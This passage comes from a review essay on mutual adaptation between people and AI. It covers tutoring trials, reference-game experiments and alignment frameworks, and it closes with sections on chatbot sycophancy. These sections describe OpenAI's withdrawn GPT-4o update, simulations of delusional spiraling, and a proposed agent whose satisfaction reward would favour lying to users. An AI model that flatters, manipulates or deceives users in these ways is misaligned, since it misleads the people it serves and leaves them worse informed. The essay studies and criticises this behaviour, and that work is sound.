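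Chung and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the Turkish trial, ran the longest trial with a positive result, which lasted five months in high schools. Every student had a language-model tutor, according to Adak and colleagues, but the researchers varied how a program chose the next practice problem. Students did better on an unaided final exam if the program adjusted the difficulty to their work than if it followed a fixed sequence. The trial is the closest modern counterpart to Pask's comparisons of adaptive and non-adaptive training, and its outcome supports him.

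Durable learning is still rarely measured, so claims about lasting benefits rest on very few experiments. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues coded, 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching in some way, but only ten directly measured what people learned. Just one of those met their standard for testing delayed retention or transfer to new material. Many of the other studies had different aims, such as building a better simulated student, so this is not a failure rate.

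### Comparisons with human teachers

The Turkish trial compared using a chatbot with practising alone. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test, which compared a custom AI tutor with a good physics class at Harvard. The 194 undergraduates studied surface tension and fluid flow in consecutive weeks, using the tutor for one topic and attending class for the other.

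Kestin and colleagues found that students learned significantly more with the tutor, and in less time. They designed the tutor around the same teaching practices as the class, so the result can't be explained by comparison with a dull lecture. But each student had the tutor to themselves, so the trial doesn't show that an AI tutor is better than a human one. It also lasted only two weeks, which is too short to show what students would remember at the end of the course.

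*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, reports a trial that compared human tutors with LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. Eedi is a British mathematics platform where students can chat with human tutors. The trial involved 165 students, aged 13 to 15, at five schools. When students got a question wrong, some received a prewritten hint. Others entered a chat and were randomly assigned either a human tutor or LearnLM. A human tutor checked every message LearnLM drafted and could edit or replace it before the student saw it.

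Students then immediately retried the question. About 93 per cent of those helped by LearnLM got it right, compared with 91 per cent of those helped by a human and 65 per cent of those who saw a hint. The first question on the next topic was a better test of learning, because students answered it before receiving any further help. On that question, 66.2 per cent answered correctly after LearnLM, 60.7 per cent after a human tutor and 56.2 per cent after a hint.

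LearnLM's advantage over human tutors was 5.5 percentage points, but the 95 per cent interval ran from −1.4 to +12.4, so the human tutors may have been slightly better. The researchers put the probability that LearnLM was better at 93.6 per cent, and were much more certain that it beat the hints. Supervising tutors approved about three quarters of the drafts unchanged, and a later review found only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. Because students never used LearnLM without supervision, the trial provides stronger evidence for a language model with a human editor than for one without.

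*StudentBench* (2026) tested AI tutors without an editor. Students took a 27-question test of verbal or quantitative reasoning, based on the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. They spent five minutes reviewing their mistakes, then had a session with one of 13 AI tutors or a human tutor, or received no tutoring. Afterwards they took a second test on the same concepts. One AI tutor produced gains statistically equivalent to those of an expert human tutor, at about 1/918 of the cost per percentage point gained.

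The saving is so large that even a somewhat less effective tutor could be worth using where the alternative is no tutor. The evidence for equivalence is less impressive, because the test gave a *p*-value of 0.044, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If the researchers ran the test on all 13 AI tutors without correcting for the number of tests, one such result could easily be due to chance.

### What adapts

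Like any chatbot, a language-model tutor normally loses what it picks up during a conversation when the conversation ends. It can retain information only through a stored profile of the student or a change to the model's weights.

In the Eedi trial, LearnLM's prompt included the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception, but nothing about previous sessions. One supervising tutor noticed this because she liked to greet students she had helped before, and LearnLM could not recognise them. If a student made the same mistake a week later, LearnLM would have had no record of which explanation had worked.

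Three of the five human supervisors whom the LearnLM team interviewed described learning from LearnLM's drafts. One said that her main aim had been to identify a student's misconception herself, but that the drafts had prompted more questions about why the student thought an answer was right. If this habit lasted, the trial led both the students and their tutors to adapt, but not the machine.

Only 20 of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues coded included a learner profile, meaning an explicit estimate of what the learner knew, and 14 of those used it to choose what the tutor did next. Even when a tutor has such information, it may have little effect on the tutoring. Adak and colleagues cite one experiment in which language models responded only slightly to information about students' errors, and another in which Spanish tutors drifted away from the level of difficulty they had been told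 to use. A simple check is to give a tutor the same question with a beginner's profile and then with an expert's. If its next message is the same, the tutor is not using the profile.

Changes to a tutor's weights usually happen before any real student uses it. Researchers can train the tutor by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely. They often use another language model to play the student, because thousands of practice conversations with children would be slow, expensive and ethically difficult. The tutor may then adapt to simulated students in ways that don't suit real ones. For example, if simulated students accept every explanation after one hint, the training will favour a tutor that stops after one hint. Adak and colleagues report that simulated students still differ from real ones in the errors they make and in how they learn.

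### Teaching the machine

In some systems, the student teaches the computer, which educational researchers call a teachable agent. Betty's Brain, one of the best known, required students to draw it a concept map, similar to the maps people made with Pask's THOUGHTSTICKER. *Exploring the Impact of an LLM-Powered Teachable Agent on Learning Gains* (2025), a study of music education, points out that students using such systems edited the agent's knowledge directly instead of discussing it. With a language model, students can teach the agent through ordinary conversation.

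They also create a new difficulty, because a language model already knows most school subjects. Students may work harder when they feel responsible for a pupil, which researchers call the protégé effect. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this benefit can disappear if the pupil is too competent. A student might begin to explain why a puck needs no push to keep moving, get a perfect account of friction in reply, and accept it.

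A prompt can tell the model to act like a beginner, but the model may not do so consistently. The paper instead proposes unlearning, which alters the model's weights so that it can no longer use certain knowledge, followed by relearning. A model changed this way would be closer to Pask's idea of a participant than one merely prompted to act ignorant. But the adaptation would be mutual only if the relearning depended on what the student taught, including her mistakes.

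Evidence on whether students learn by teaching a language model is mixed. *Chrysalis* (2025), which describes a system for comparing students who teach an AI agent with students who learn from one, cites earlier work in which teaching a language-model pupil improved learning. It also cites a study in which talking freely to the agent worked better than choosing sentences from a list, though it took longer. In Ruffle&Riley, a learner explains a text to an agent playing a student, while a second agent plays a professor. Adak and colleagues report that Ruffle&Riley increased engagement but gave no significant short-term advantage over reading.

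That falls well short of the large benefits Pask reported for students who had to explain what they had learned. One possible reason is that teaching an agent is less demanding than teachback, in which the listener knows the topic and keeps testing the explanation until it works. An agent that doesn't know the topic, or pretends not to, can accept a bad explanation as readily as a good one.

An automated teachback would need a model that asks the student for an explanation, tests it on a new case, and doesn't let the student move on until the explanation works. LearnLM did part of this by asking students why they had chosen their answers. But the trial compared whole tutoring sessions, so it didn't measure the effect of those questions separately. Researchers could measure it by asking half the students to explain each correct answer, letting the rest move on without explaining, and testing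 everyone a week later without the tutor.

### The student who wants the answer

A student's wish for an immediate answer conflicts, in the short term, with the purpose of a tutor built to withhold it. An ordinary chatbot gives her the answer when she asks. FutureEd describes a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as part of growing evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking that leads to learning. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) similarly warns that general-purpose chatbots without guardrails can harm critical thinking. Microsoft sells such tools, so it had little commercial reason to exaggerate the problem.

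Developers can train a tutor to withhold solutions, but this involves a trade-off. Adak and colleagues describe experiments with simulated students in which rewarding the tutor for solved problems made it give away more solutions, while rewarding better teaching meant that fewer students finished the problem. A determined student can also try to get the solution by arguing, pleading or claiming to be a teacher checking the answer key. A model inclined to please its user will presumably give in sooner. Even if the tutor never gives in, the student may get the solution from another chatbot.

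If a tutor gives more help after each failure, a student could pretend to be confused until the hints reveal the answer. The tutor would then record her as a weak student and make her next problems easier. Some of Pask's learners did something similar with his machines.

In the Eedi trial, a human tutor settled the disagreement, often in the student's favour. Tutors most often edited LearnLM's drafts to change the pace so that students did not become exasperated. These changes made up 44.3 per cent of the edits and affected about 410 messages, or one draft in nine. One tutor described a student replying, "I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" when LearnLM asked the student to dig deeper into a correct answer.

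Whether the tutor should let the student go depends on whether he understands the method. If he does, more questions waste his time, and he and the tutor want the same thing. If he guessed, he wants to leave while the tutor wants him to learn, and explaining the tutor's reasons may not change his mind. A new problem of the same kind could help show which is true in a minute or two, much faster than a long Socratic dialogue.

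The student can also refuse to take part. Khanmigo, a tutor from the education charity Khan Academy, reaches millions of students, but Adak and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which long-term access to it did not automatically lead to substantive tutoring. Schools can require students to log in, and developers can make the tutor withhold answers, but neither can make students think about its hints.

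## Frameworks and experiments in bidirectional alignment

Whether an AI tutor works depends on both how students use it and how developers train it. Bidirectional alignment research has a framework that covers both sides for AI in general, but few experiments in which both the people and the AI change.

### Two directions and four questions

Shen and colleagues started with 34,213 publications from January 2019 to January 2024 and narrowed them to 411, which 13 researchers coded. They later turned the review into a paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Shen, Knearem and colleagues' *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2025). The framework sorts research into two directions, each with two questions:

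| Direction | Question | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Aligning AI to humans | Which human values do researchers study, and how do people specify them? | Ratings, written principles, options that users discard |
| Aligning AI to humans | How can developers build those values into AI? | Training on human feedback, customising a model for a group |
| Aligning humans to AI | How can people learn to perceive, explain and criticise AI? | AI literacy courses, explanations, audits |
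| Aligning humans to AI | How do people and society change their behaviour and respond to AI? | Working with AI partners, learning from AI tutors, regulation |

The framework takes human values, which differ between people, as the target of alignment, so "aligning humans to AI" does not require people to adopt a machine's goals. Someone who audits a model and finds it biased contributes to this direction of alignment, as does a legislature that restricts the model. The framework also includes people who never use AI but are affected by it.

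Even so, the human direction can move work from developers to users. One of its categories covers adjusting people's mental models of an AI when the AI is not aligned with them. Suppose a hospital's transcription assistant sometimes writes down the wrong dose. Training doctors to check every dose is sensible until the supplier fixes the fault. But if 200 doctors each spend five minutes a day checking, the hospital loses almost 17 hours of their time every day, and the supplier has less reason to fix a fault that no longer harms anyone. The framework includes changing the doctors' habits and changing the software, but it doesn't tell the hospital which to choose. A reasonable default is for whoever can fix the fault once for everybody to do so.

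Adapting to a faulty tool can also weaken the skill people need to catch its faults. A doctor who hasn't written her own notes for two years may be worse at spotting a wrong dose, even if the hospital trained her well. *Position: AI as Part of Self* (2026) lists deskilling and people's tendency to let a machine decide what is true among the failures that researchers miss if they study the AI on its own. It argues that alignment research should study the person and the AI as one system.

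The framework classifies research, so a study doesn't have to cover both directions, and few do. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review published in September, found eight works in which the AI adapted to people, twelve in which people adapted to the AI, and seven in which each adapted to the other. Kumar and colleagues reported a far higher share of two-way studies, but they had searched for such studies. According to the newer review, almost no benchmark measures whether a person and an AI work better together as they adapt.

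### Two networks on a grid

*Co-Alignment* (Li and Song, 2025) presents Bidirectional Cognitive Alignment, a system designed to let humans and machines adapt to each other. Its main test used a neural network in place of a person.

The test takes place on an 8 × 8 grid with obstacles on 20 to 30 per cent of the squares. The AI has to reach a goal but sees only the 3 × 3 area around itself. The simulated human sees the whole map and sends messages from a vocabulary of four compass points, the numbers one to four, two landmark symbols and two commands. If the goal is three squares to the east, the human might send "E" and "3". The AI can send requests and proposals back.

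Both networks can change how they use these messages. The simulated human has a table of what to send in each situation, and has a one in ten chance of updating it whenever it receives a message from the AI or advice from a third network, called the instructor. Random errors change about one symbol in twenty. The AI has a "protocol generator" that uses the state of the task, the AI's uncertainty, and its recent errors and rewards to pick a code. This code determines which messages the AI is likely to send. Another component translates the simulated human's internal states into the AI's format, so that training can bring the two closer.

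The two networks also share one reward. They gain 50 points for reaching the goal and lose 1 for each step, 5 for each collision and 0.05 for each symbol in a message. A successful run with 20 steps, one collision and 30 symbols scores 50 − 20 − 5 − 1.5 = 23.5. A run ends after 80 steps if the AI has not reached the goal.

Training minimises a loss, which in simplified notation is:

*L* = *T* + *λ*₁·max(0, *D*₁ − *τ*₁) + *λ*₂·max(0, *D*₂ − *τ*₂) + *R*

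*T* is low when the pair does well on the task. *D*₁ measures how far the AI's behaviour has drifted from where it started, *τ*₁ is the drift allowed without penalty, and *λ*₁ is the weight of the penalty. *D*₂, *τ*₂ and *λ*₂ are the same quantities for the simulated human. *R* combines penalties for complicated messages, mismatched internal states and advice from the instructor.

The drift measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. If *q* is the original probability of each action and *p* the new one, *D* is the sum of *p*·ln(*p*/*q*) over all the actions. For example, if an AI originally turned left or right at a junction with equal probability, *D* is 0.08 when training changes the split to 70–30 and 0.37 when it changes the split to 90–10. With a limit of 0.2, the smaller change incurs no penalty, while the larger one exceeds the limit by 0.17.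 Training raises *λ* for as long as the drift is over the limit, so the penalty for a lasting excess keeps growing, but the excess is never strictly forbidden.

This measure shows how much behaviour has changed but not whether it has improved. A shift to 90 per cent left turns and a shift to 90 per cent right turns both give 0.37, even if one leads to the goal and the other into a wall. A limit on a person's drift would likewise restrict learning as well as decline. It would also be hard to enforce, because Li and Song can add a penalty when training a simulated human, but nobody can do that to a real one. A designer could instead restrict only what the AI does and measure how much its user changes.

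The system reached the goal in 85.5 per cent of runs, compared with 70.3 per cent for a baseline in which only the AI adapted. Runs averaged 53.8 steps with the system and 59.7 with the baseline. If every failed run used all 80 steps, successful runs took about 49 steps with the system and 51 with the baseline, so the main benefit was fewer failures rather than quicker routes.

It isn't clear that mutual adaptation caused the improvement, because the baseline also lacked learned messages, translation between internal states and an instructor. A fairer baseline would have kept all three and frozen only the simulated human. Li and Song also report that "mutual adaptation" was 230 per cent better than the baseline (89.6 per cent against 27.2), but that comparison means little because the baseline's human could not adapt.

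The paper's tests of 15 variants raise a more serious doubt. No variant succeeded in more than 16 per cent of runs, although some differed from the main system only in a setting or the size of a component, and the paper says the conditions matched those of the main experiment. Reported rates such as 0.0313 and 0.1563 also correspond to one and five successes in 32 runs, and can't come from the 500 runs per variant that the paper describes. Shorter training might explain the low success rates, but the discussion of the variants doesn't mention the gap between them and the main system. The latest version, from 18 November 2025, leaves the main results unchanged and adds a statement that language models helped to develop the ideas, write the code and draft the text. Until somebody reproduces the 85.5 per cent result, it is weak evidence even about simulated partners.

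Because the networks share one reward, the design also rules out conflicting goals. The simulated human and the AI can't have different target squares, for example, or be rewarded differently for taking a slow route. The machines in Pask's Colloquy of Mobiles cooperated too, but two of them also competed for one bar, and the grid has no equivalent. Li and Song acknowledge that they used no real people and only short runs, and that a technical limit on drift can't determine how much influence an AI should have on human thinking.

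### People and models naming pictures

The best experiments with real people use a reference game, which psychologists have studied since the 1960s. A speaker describes one picture from a set, and a listener tries to pick it out. The same pictures appear repeatedly, so the two players soon settle on short names for them.

*Continual Adaptation for Efficient Machine Communication* (Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues, 2019) reports an early experiment that paired 57 people with a model acting as the listener. Each person described four very similar photographs six times each. After every turn, the program slightly updated the model's weights using the person's message and the correct picture. The model's accuracy rose from 37 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent expected by chance, to 93 per cent. People also shortened their descriptions, but apparently only once the model had begun to improve,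 so each side seems to have changed in response to the other.

Hawkins and colleagues tested whether people had found wordings that even an unchanging model could understand. They gave the recorded messages to a copy of the model that did not learn, and its accuracy stayed just above chance, so the model's learning was necessary. But people wrote these messages for a partner that was improving, and they might have written differently for one that kept failing. Hawkins and colleagues recommend testing people live with a model that does not adapt. They also didn't retest the pairs later, so the experiment can't show how long the changes lasted.

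Hawkins and colleagues limited drift with the same kind of measure as Li and Song, but only on the model's side. Learning one person's usage reduced the model's accuracy on unrelated pictures by 10 per cent without the limit and by 2 per cent with it. A limit makes sense here because it protects knowledge that the model will need with its next partner.

Later results with general-purpose chat models are less encouraging. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), partners took turns as speaker and listener for 50 rounds, using ten tangrams, which are abstract figures made of simple shapes. Each tangram appeared once in every block of ten rounds. The researchers did not tell people whether their partner was a person or GPT-5.

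| Pair | Accuracy in first block | Accuracy by the end | Words per description by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | About 70% | About 30 |

People could agree on names with other people, and GPT-5 could with copies of itself, but people and GPT-5 did badly together. People mostly used analogies, such as "the ice skater", while GPT-5 tended to list triangles and angles. People often proposed short names that GPT-5 did not adopt. When GPT-5 spoke to a copy of itself, it reused more of a description that had worked than of one that had failed. With a human listener, it showed no significant difference.

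The researchers then told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions short and shorten them further as the game went on. Its messages became as short as people's, and 59 per cent of its partners thought it was human. Accuracy improved slightly but remained well below that of pairs of people, so GPT-5 could imitate the style of a shared convention without helping to build one.

A model may not need to change its weights to adapt to a person. The 2019 model did so and GPT-5 did not, but the experiments also differed in their pictures and in who spoke, and two copies of GPT-5 reached 99 per cent with fixed weights. Training beforehand may be enough. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) trained a speaker model in simulated games that rewarded success and penalised long messages. Jones and colleagues report that it then formed conventions with human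 listeners, although it was always the speaker. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) trained general language models on examples from human conversations. These models became better at the reference game without having practised it.

*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026) supports the finding that mixed pairs struggle. Jones and colleagues say that its human–AI pairs formed no conventions when describing pictures of baskets. Its AI–AI pairs also failed and became less accurate, so even two copies of a model do not always succeed.

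### Adapting grammar

Language models adapt their grammar more readily. In *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025) gave 17 versions of GPT-4o different styles of speech and had every pair discuss what makes a day good. They excluded 12 conversations that had become repetitive, leaving 124.

The researchers split each conversation into two halves. For each grammatical structure that one speaker used in the second half, such as a particular way of building a noun phrase, they checked whether the other speaker had used it in the first half. They then made the same check against an unrelated conversation. For a structure of average frequency, the odds of a match were about 22 per cent higher within the same conversation. In telephone calls between people, the figure was about 26 per cent.

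To follow the process more closely, Kandra and colleagues had one pair of agents hold hundreds of conversations. The agents' grammar became more similar throughout, changing most at the start. No people took part, and the change did not persist after a conversation ended, so this does not count as mutual adaptation.

More similar grammar also doesn't mean that two speakers understand each other. In the tangram experiment, mixed pairs used somewhat more consistent wording over time, but they still chose the wrong figure about three times in ten at the end.

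*Talking Past the Machine* (2026) found that accommodation also works differently between a person and an AI than between two people. Hedges and apologies were followed by more accommodation in the next turn when a person used them, but by less when an AI did. The usual level of accommodation varied about 55 times as much from one human–AI conversation to another as it did across conversations between two people. Two people tended to recover after a turn with little accommodation, while a conversation with an AI tended to stay near its starting level. These are correlations, so they don't show that a better opening would fix a bad conversation, but that would be easy to test.

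### Cooperation and conflicting payoffs

*CooT* (2025) describes an agent for cooperative games that adapts to a partner by using a record of their earlier play. In a study, 36 people each played eight consecutive rounds with each agent being compared, and half preferred this one to the others. Many noticed that it coordinated better as play continued. The preference is good evidence that the AI adapted usefully, but it doesn't establish how much the people changed.

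*NestRL* (2026) trains agents for mutual adaptation. In its simulations, one agent learns to take the initiative or probe its partner while the other waits and follows. The paper compares this pattern with those van Zoelen and colleagues observed between people and robots. In its study with people, 25 participants played a cooking game for about 15 minutes. That may be long enough to learn a partner's habits, but probably not to find out whether the new strategies last.

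Players in these games want the same result. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) is more informative about conflict because it uses a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a typical version, two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player therefore does better in any single round by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they keep cooperating than if they keep defecting.

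When players could talk before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more often with an AI than with another person. Their strategies also seemed to differ. With a human partner, 40 per cent of people used tit-for-tat, the most common strategy, in which a player copies the other's last move. Nobody appeared to use it with the AI. Instead, 40 per cent cooperated unconditionally, compared with 15 per cent of those with a human partner.

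In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, more cooperation may involve less adaptation. Someone who plays tit-for-tat responds to each defection, while someone who cooperates whatever her partner does could be exploited by an AI without withdrawing her cooperation. But the two strategies look the same against a partner that never defects. To distinguish them reliably, researchers would have to make the AI defect at planned moments and record what people do next.

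### An agent that manages its user's trust

The experiments so far let people change but do not give the machine the task of changing them. Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) propose an agent with this task in *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, a paper in the speculative ideas track at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. In an assistance game, a machine tries to learn a goal that a person already has, but this agent would also try to influence the person's trust, expectations and comfort.

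The agent can't observe a person's state of mind directly, so it estimates that state from cues such as her words, face and posture. It also models how each of its actions, or inaction, might change that state. Its reward depends on both progress on the task and the person's satisfaction. For example, a robot that detects someone losing trust in it might slow down or explain its movements, even though the task would then take longer.

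Tsoi and colleagues draw on the psychological finding that satisfaction depends on how results compare with expectations. If a robot takes ten minutes to deliver a parcel that its user expects in eight, she will be disappointed unless the robot gets faster or changes her expectation. Telling her to expect it in ten minutes would be accurate, but telling her fifteen would give her a pleasant surprise, so a reward based only on satisfaction would favour the lie.

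They call this problem "influential inseparability", meaning that an agent able to influence someone for the better can use the same mechanism to influence her for the worse. They reply that an agent's actions affect people anyway, so it is safer to include those effects in the model, where designers can limit them. They suggest, for instance, capping how fast an agent may change someone's trust. This is a fair point about measurement, but a manipulative agent would also need a model of how to change someone's mind. A designer could use the model to detect influence without rewarding the agent for it. A cap on speed would not prevent the delivery robot's lie either, since small daily falsehoods could stay below any such limit.

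The evidence so far is preliminary. Researchers told students to drive Boston Dynamics' Spot robot either competently or incompetently. Observers who didn't know the instructions mostly rated the competent driving higher, with a correlation of 0.69. The experiment shows that people notice bad driving, but it didn't test whether an agent can estimate and repair trust, because people controlled the robot throughout.

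The proposal also does not specify what should happen when the person and the agent want different things. The two parts of the reward can conflict, and the agent's builder decides how to balance them. If a user prefers to remain suspicious of a robot, the robot is designed to manage her suspicion, even though it may be the most accurate judgment available to her.

### Influence and resemblance

Many of these systems resemble the work of Ashby, Pask and von Foerster, but the papers describing them mostly cite other sources. Li and Song, Tsoi and colleagues, and Kandra and colleagues cite none of the three, though Tsoi and colleagues do cite Wiener's 1960 article. Li and Song's sources on collaboration include the psychologist Herbert Clark and the economist Thomas Schelling. Hawkins and colleagues take their account of conventions from Clark and the philosopher David Lewis.

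The closer predecessors are in robotics. Kumar and colleagues cite a formal model of mutual adaptation between people and robots that Nikolaidis and colleagues published in 2016, and Tsoi and colleagues cite a 2022 summary of work on co-adaptive robots. The cyberneticians may have had some influence through intermediaries, but these reference lists give no evidence of it, so their work counts as anticipation rather than demonstrated influence. NeurIPS's *Workshop on Dynamic Alignment in Human-AI Coupled Systems* (2026) shares the word "coupled" with Ashby, but engineers and mathematicians use it too, so the word alone is not evidence that the organisers took it from him. The workshop is due to meet on 11 December, and its organisers include Shen and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

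*Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* uses Pask's terms and explicitly describes its control system as second-order cybernetics. Agents sense, plan and act in one loop, while a higher loop reorganises them and can merge or split groups of them. However, this design is closer to the two loops of Ashby's homeostat than to second-order cybernetics, because adding a higher loop does not bring in the observer's purpose.

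Rebecca Johnson's thesis, *Measuring the Machine*, quotes Mead and treats the observer, the person who evaluates a model, as part of what the evaluation measures. In one test, Johnson asked Google's LaMDA model about family in nearly equivalent ways, using words such as "important", "not important" and "unimportant", and got different answers. Part of what looked like the model's values therefore came from the wording of the question.

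Johnson's benchmark deals with this by asking each question in several wordings and averaging the results. It compares the spread of the model's answers with the answers people in different countries gave to the World Values Survey, instead of marking the model right or wrong. A careful survey researcher might have varied the wording without cybernetics, and Johnson also draws on the philosophy of physics. But the thesis lets an evaluator check von Foerster's general claim by changing the question and measuring how much the answer changes.

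## Sycophancy and feedback loops between people and chatbots

Pask thought that people who used his machines mainly wanted a stable relationship with them, and he judged Musicolour partly by how completely it absorbed the performer. By that standard, some of the most harmful conversations between people and chatbots would count as successes, because users sent tens of thousands of messages and formed strong bonds with the chatbot. A common fault in these conversations is sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with users, flatter them or endorse what they do, whether or not they are right.

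### How approval rewards agreement

Developers refine a chatbot by reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated replies more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the rating combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, is safe and pleases users.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he was right to miss his brother's wedding after a quarrel. In this invented example, an honest reply that he owes his brother an apology scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering reply that he was right to protect himself scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20 per cent of the total score and quality the rest, the honest reply scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.66. At 40 per cent, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68. The flattering reply comes out ahead whenever approval's share exceeds one third,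 even if nobody intended to reward flattery.

The flattering reply also changes the man. He is now more certain that he was right, so he asks how to answer his brother's complaints instead of whether to apologise. The chatbot helps him, and he gives it a thumbs-up. If the company trains the next version on such ratings, the feedback loop is complete, and the chatbot can raise its own ratings by changing what its user wants. The man and the model adapt at different speeds, though. He may change his mind in an evening, but the model's weights change only when the company retrains it, usually on ratings from many other people.

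### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the updated model was "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

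The update had combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also found that the chatbot's memory of a user sometimes made the effects of sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy in general.

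Before its release, the GPT-4o update did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. It promised to add such tests and to let behavioural problems block a release even when users' ratings were good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had said it focused too much on short-term feedback.

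This account is good evidence of how OpenAI made the decision, because it reflects poorly on the company. It is weaker evidence of the cause, because OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and gave no measurements. The case does show that approval from a small group of users was a poor test of the update. OpenAI concluded that something was wrong only after it had released the update and spent two days monitoring early use and internal signals, including user feedback.

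### A rational user can still go wrong

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who reasons perfectly but is unsure about a fact, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round she states an opinion, which is more likely to be the one she currently favours. The chatbot then gives her a piece of evidence and she updates her belief. Some replies report evidence impartially, while sycophantic replies select or invent whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated.

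Each piece of evidence is weak, with a three in five chance of pointing towards the truth. A user who trusts the chatbot therefore responds to each piece by multiplying her odds in favour of the answer it supports by (3/5)/(2/5), or 1.5. If she starts with even odds and hears 12 more pieces of evidence for the false answer than for the true one, her odds in favour of the false answer rise to 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1, which makes her more than 99 per cent sure of it.

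Simulated users talking to an impartial chatbot very rarely became that confident in the false answer within 100 rounds. When every reply was sycophantic, about half did. The conversation then had two eigenbehaviours, certainty of the truth and certainty of the falsehood, and which one a user reached depended on the opinions she happened to express early on.

Requiring the chatbot to be truthful reduced the problem but did not remove it. The simulated chatbot chose between two pieces of evidence in each round. Each piece had a 40 per cent chance of being misleading, so the chance that at least one was misleading was 1 − 0.6², or 64 per cent. A chatbot that never lies can therefore usually find something true that supports a mistaken user. Warning users also helped, though moderately sycophantic chatbots still misled them more often than an impartial one did. Very sycophantic chatbots were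 less dangerous to these users because the flattery was easier to detect.

Chandra and colleagues regard their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well real people could resist. But the simulated user gets all her evidence from the chatbot, so someone who is worse at probability but also asks her doctor might do better.

### How a small bias grew

Experiments with people show that a machine can pass on an exaggerated version of a human bias. In the main experiment in Glickman and Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group was, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on the answers. Then 50 new people gave their own answers, saw the network's, and could change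 their minds. In a parallel chain, other people took the network's place.

| Share of groups judged "more sad" | Chain with an AI | Chain with people only |
|---|---|---|
| First 50 people | 53% | 53% |
| Partner that learned from their answers | 65% | 55% |
| New people, before meeting the partner | 50% | 51% |
| New people, while working with the partner | 56% | 51% |

When the new participants interacted with the AI, their share of "more sad" answers rose from 51 per cent in the first block of trials to 61 per cent in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the network's, so they weren't just copying. The share did not rise significantly with human partners.

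The network exaggerated the bias because the answers it was trained on were inconsistent. If the faces were uninformative and 53 per cent of the answers were "more sad", a network that always answered "more sad" would match 53 per cent of them. One that randomly gave that answer 53 per cent of the time would match 0.53² + 0.47², or about 50 per cent. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training a network on random answers with the same slight bias, and it labelled every group sad.

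People also gave more weight to a partner they believed was an AI. They changed their answers in 33 per cent of disagreements with the AI and 11 per cent of disagreements with people. When the researchers told participants that the AI was a person, they still picked up its bias, but less strongly.

The whole project involved 1,401 participants and several other tasks. In one task, people estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right. A biased algorithm made their estimates more biased, while an accurate one made them more accurate. The two algorithms had equally large effects, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

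Glickman and Sharot's study is strong evidence that people learn a machine's bias, at least during an experiment. It is weaker evidence of a continuing loop, because they did not retrain the network on the people it had influenced. The first group changed the network, which then changed a different group, so the adaptation was never mutual. They also left open how long the effect lasts.

### Advice about quarrels

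Chatbots can also affect how people judge their own behaviour. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51 per cent of cases.

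They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Compared with people who had a critical chatbot, those who had a sycophantic one rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about 10 per cent less willing to make amends. Yet they rated the chatbot's replies more highly, trusted it more and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again.

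People's ratings would therefore have favoured the chatbot that left them less willing to apologise. But the experiments had no neutral group, because people tended to interpret neutral replies as approval. So some of the difference may come from the critical chatbot persuading people that they were wrong. The experiments also mostly measured intentions after a single conversation, so they can't show whether anyone lost a friend.

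### Delusions in long conversations

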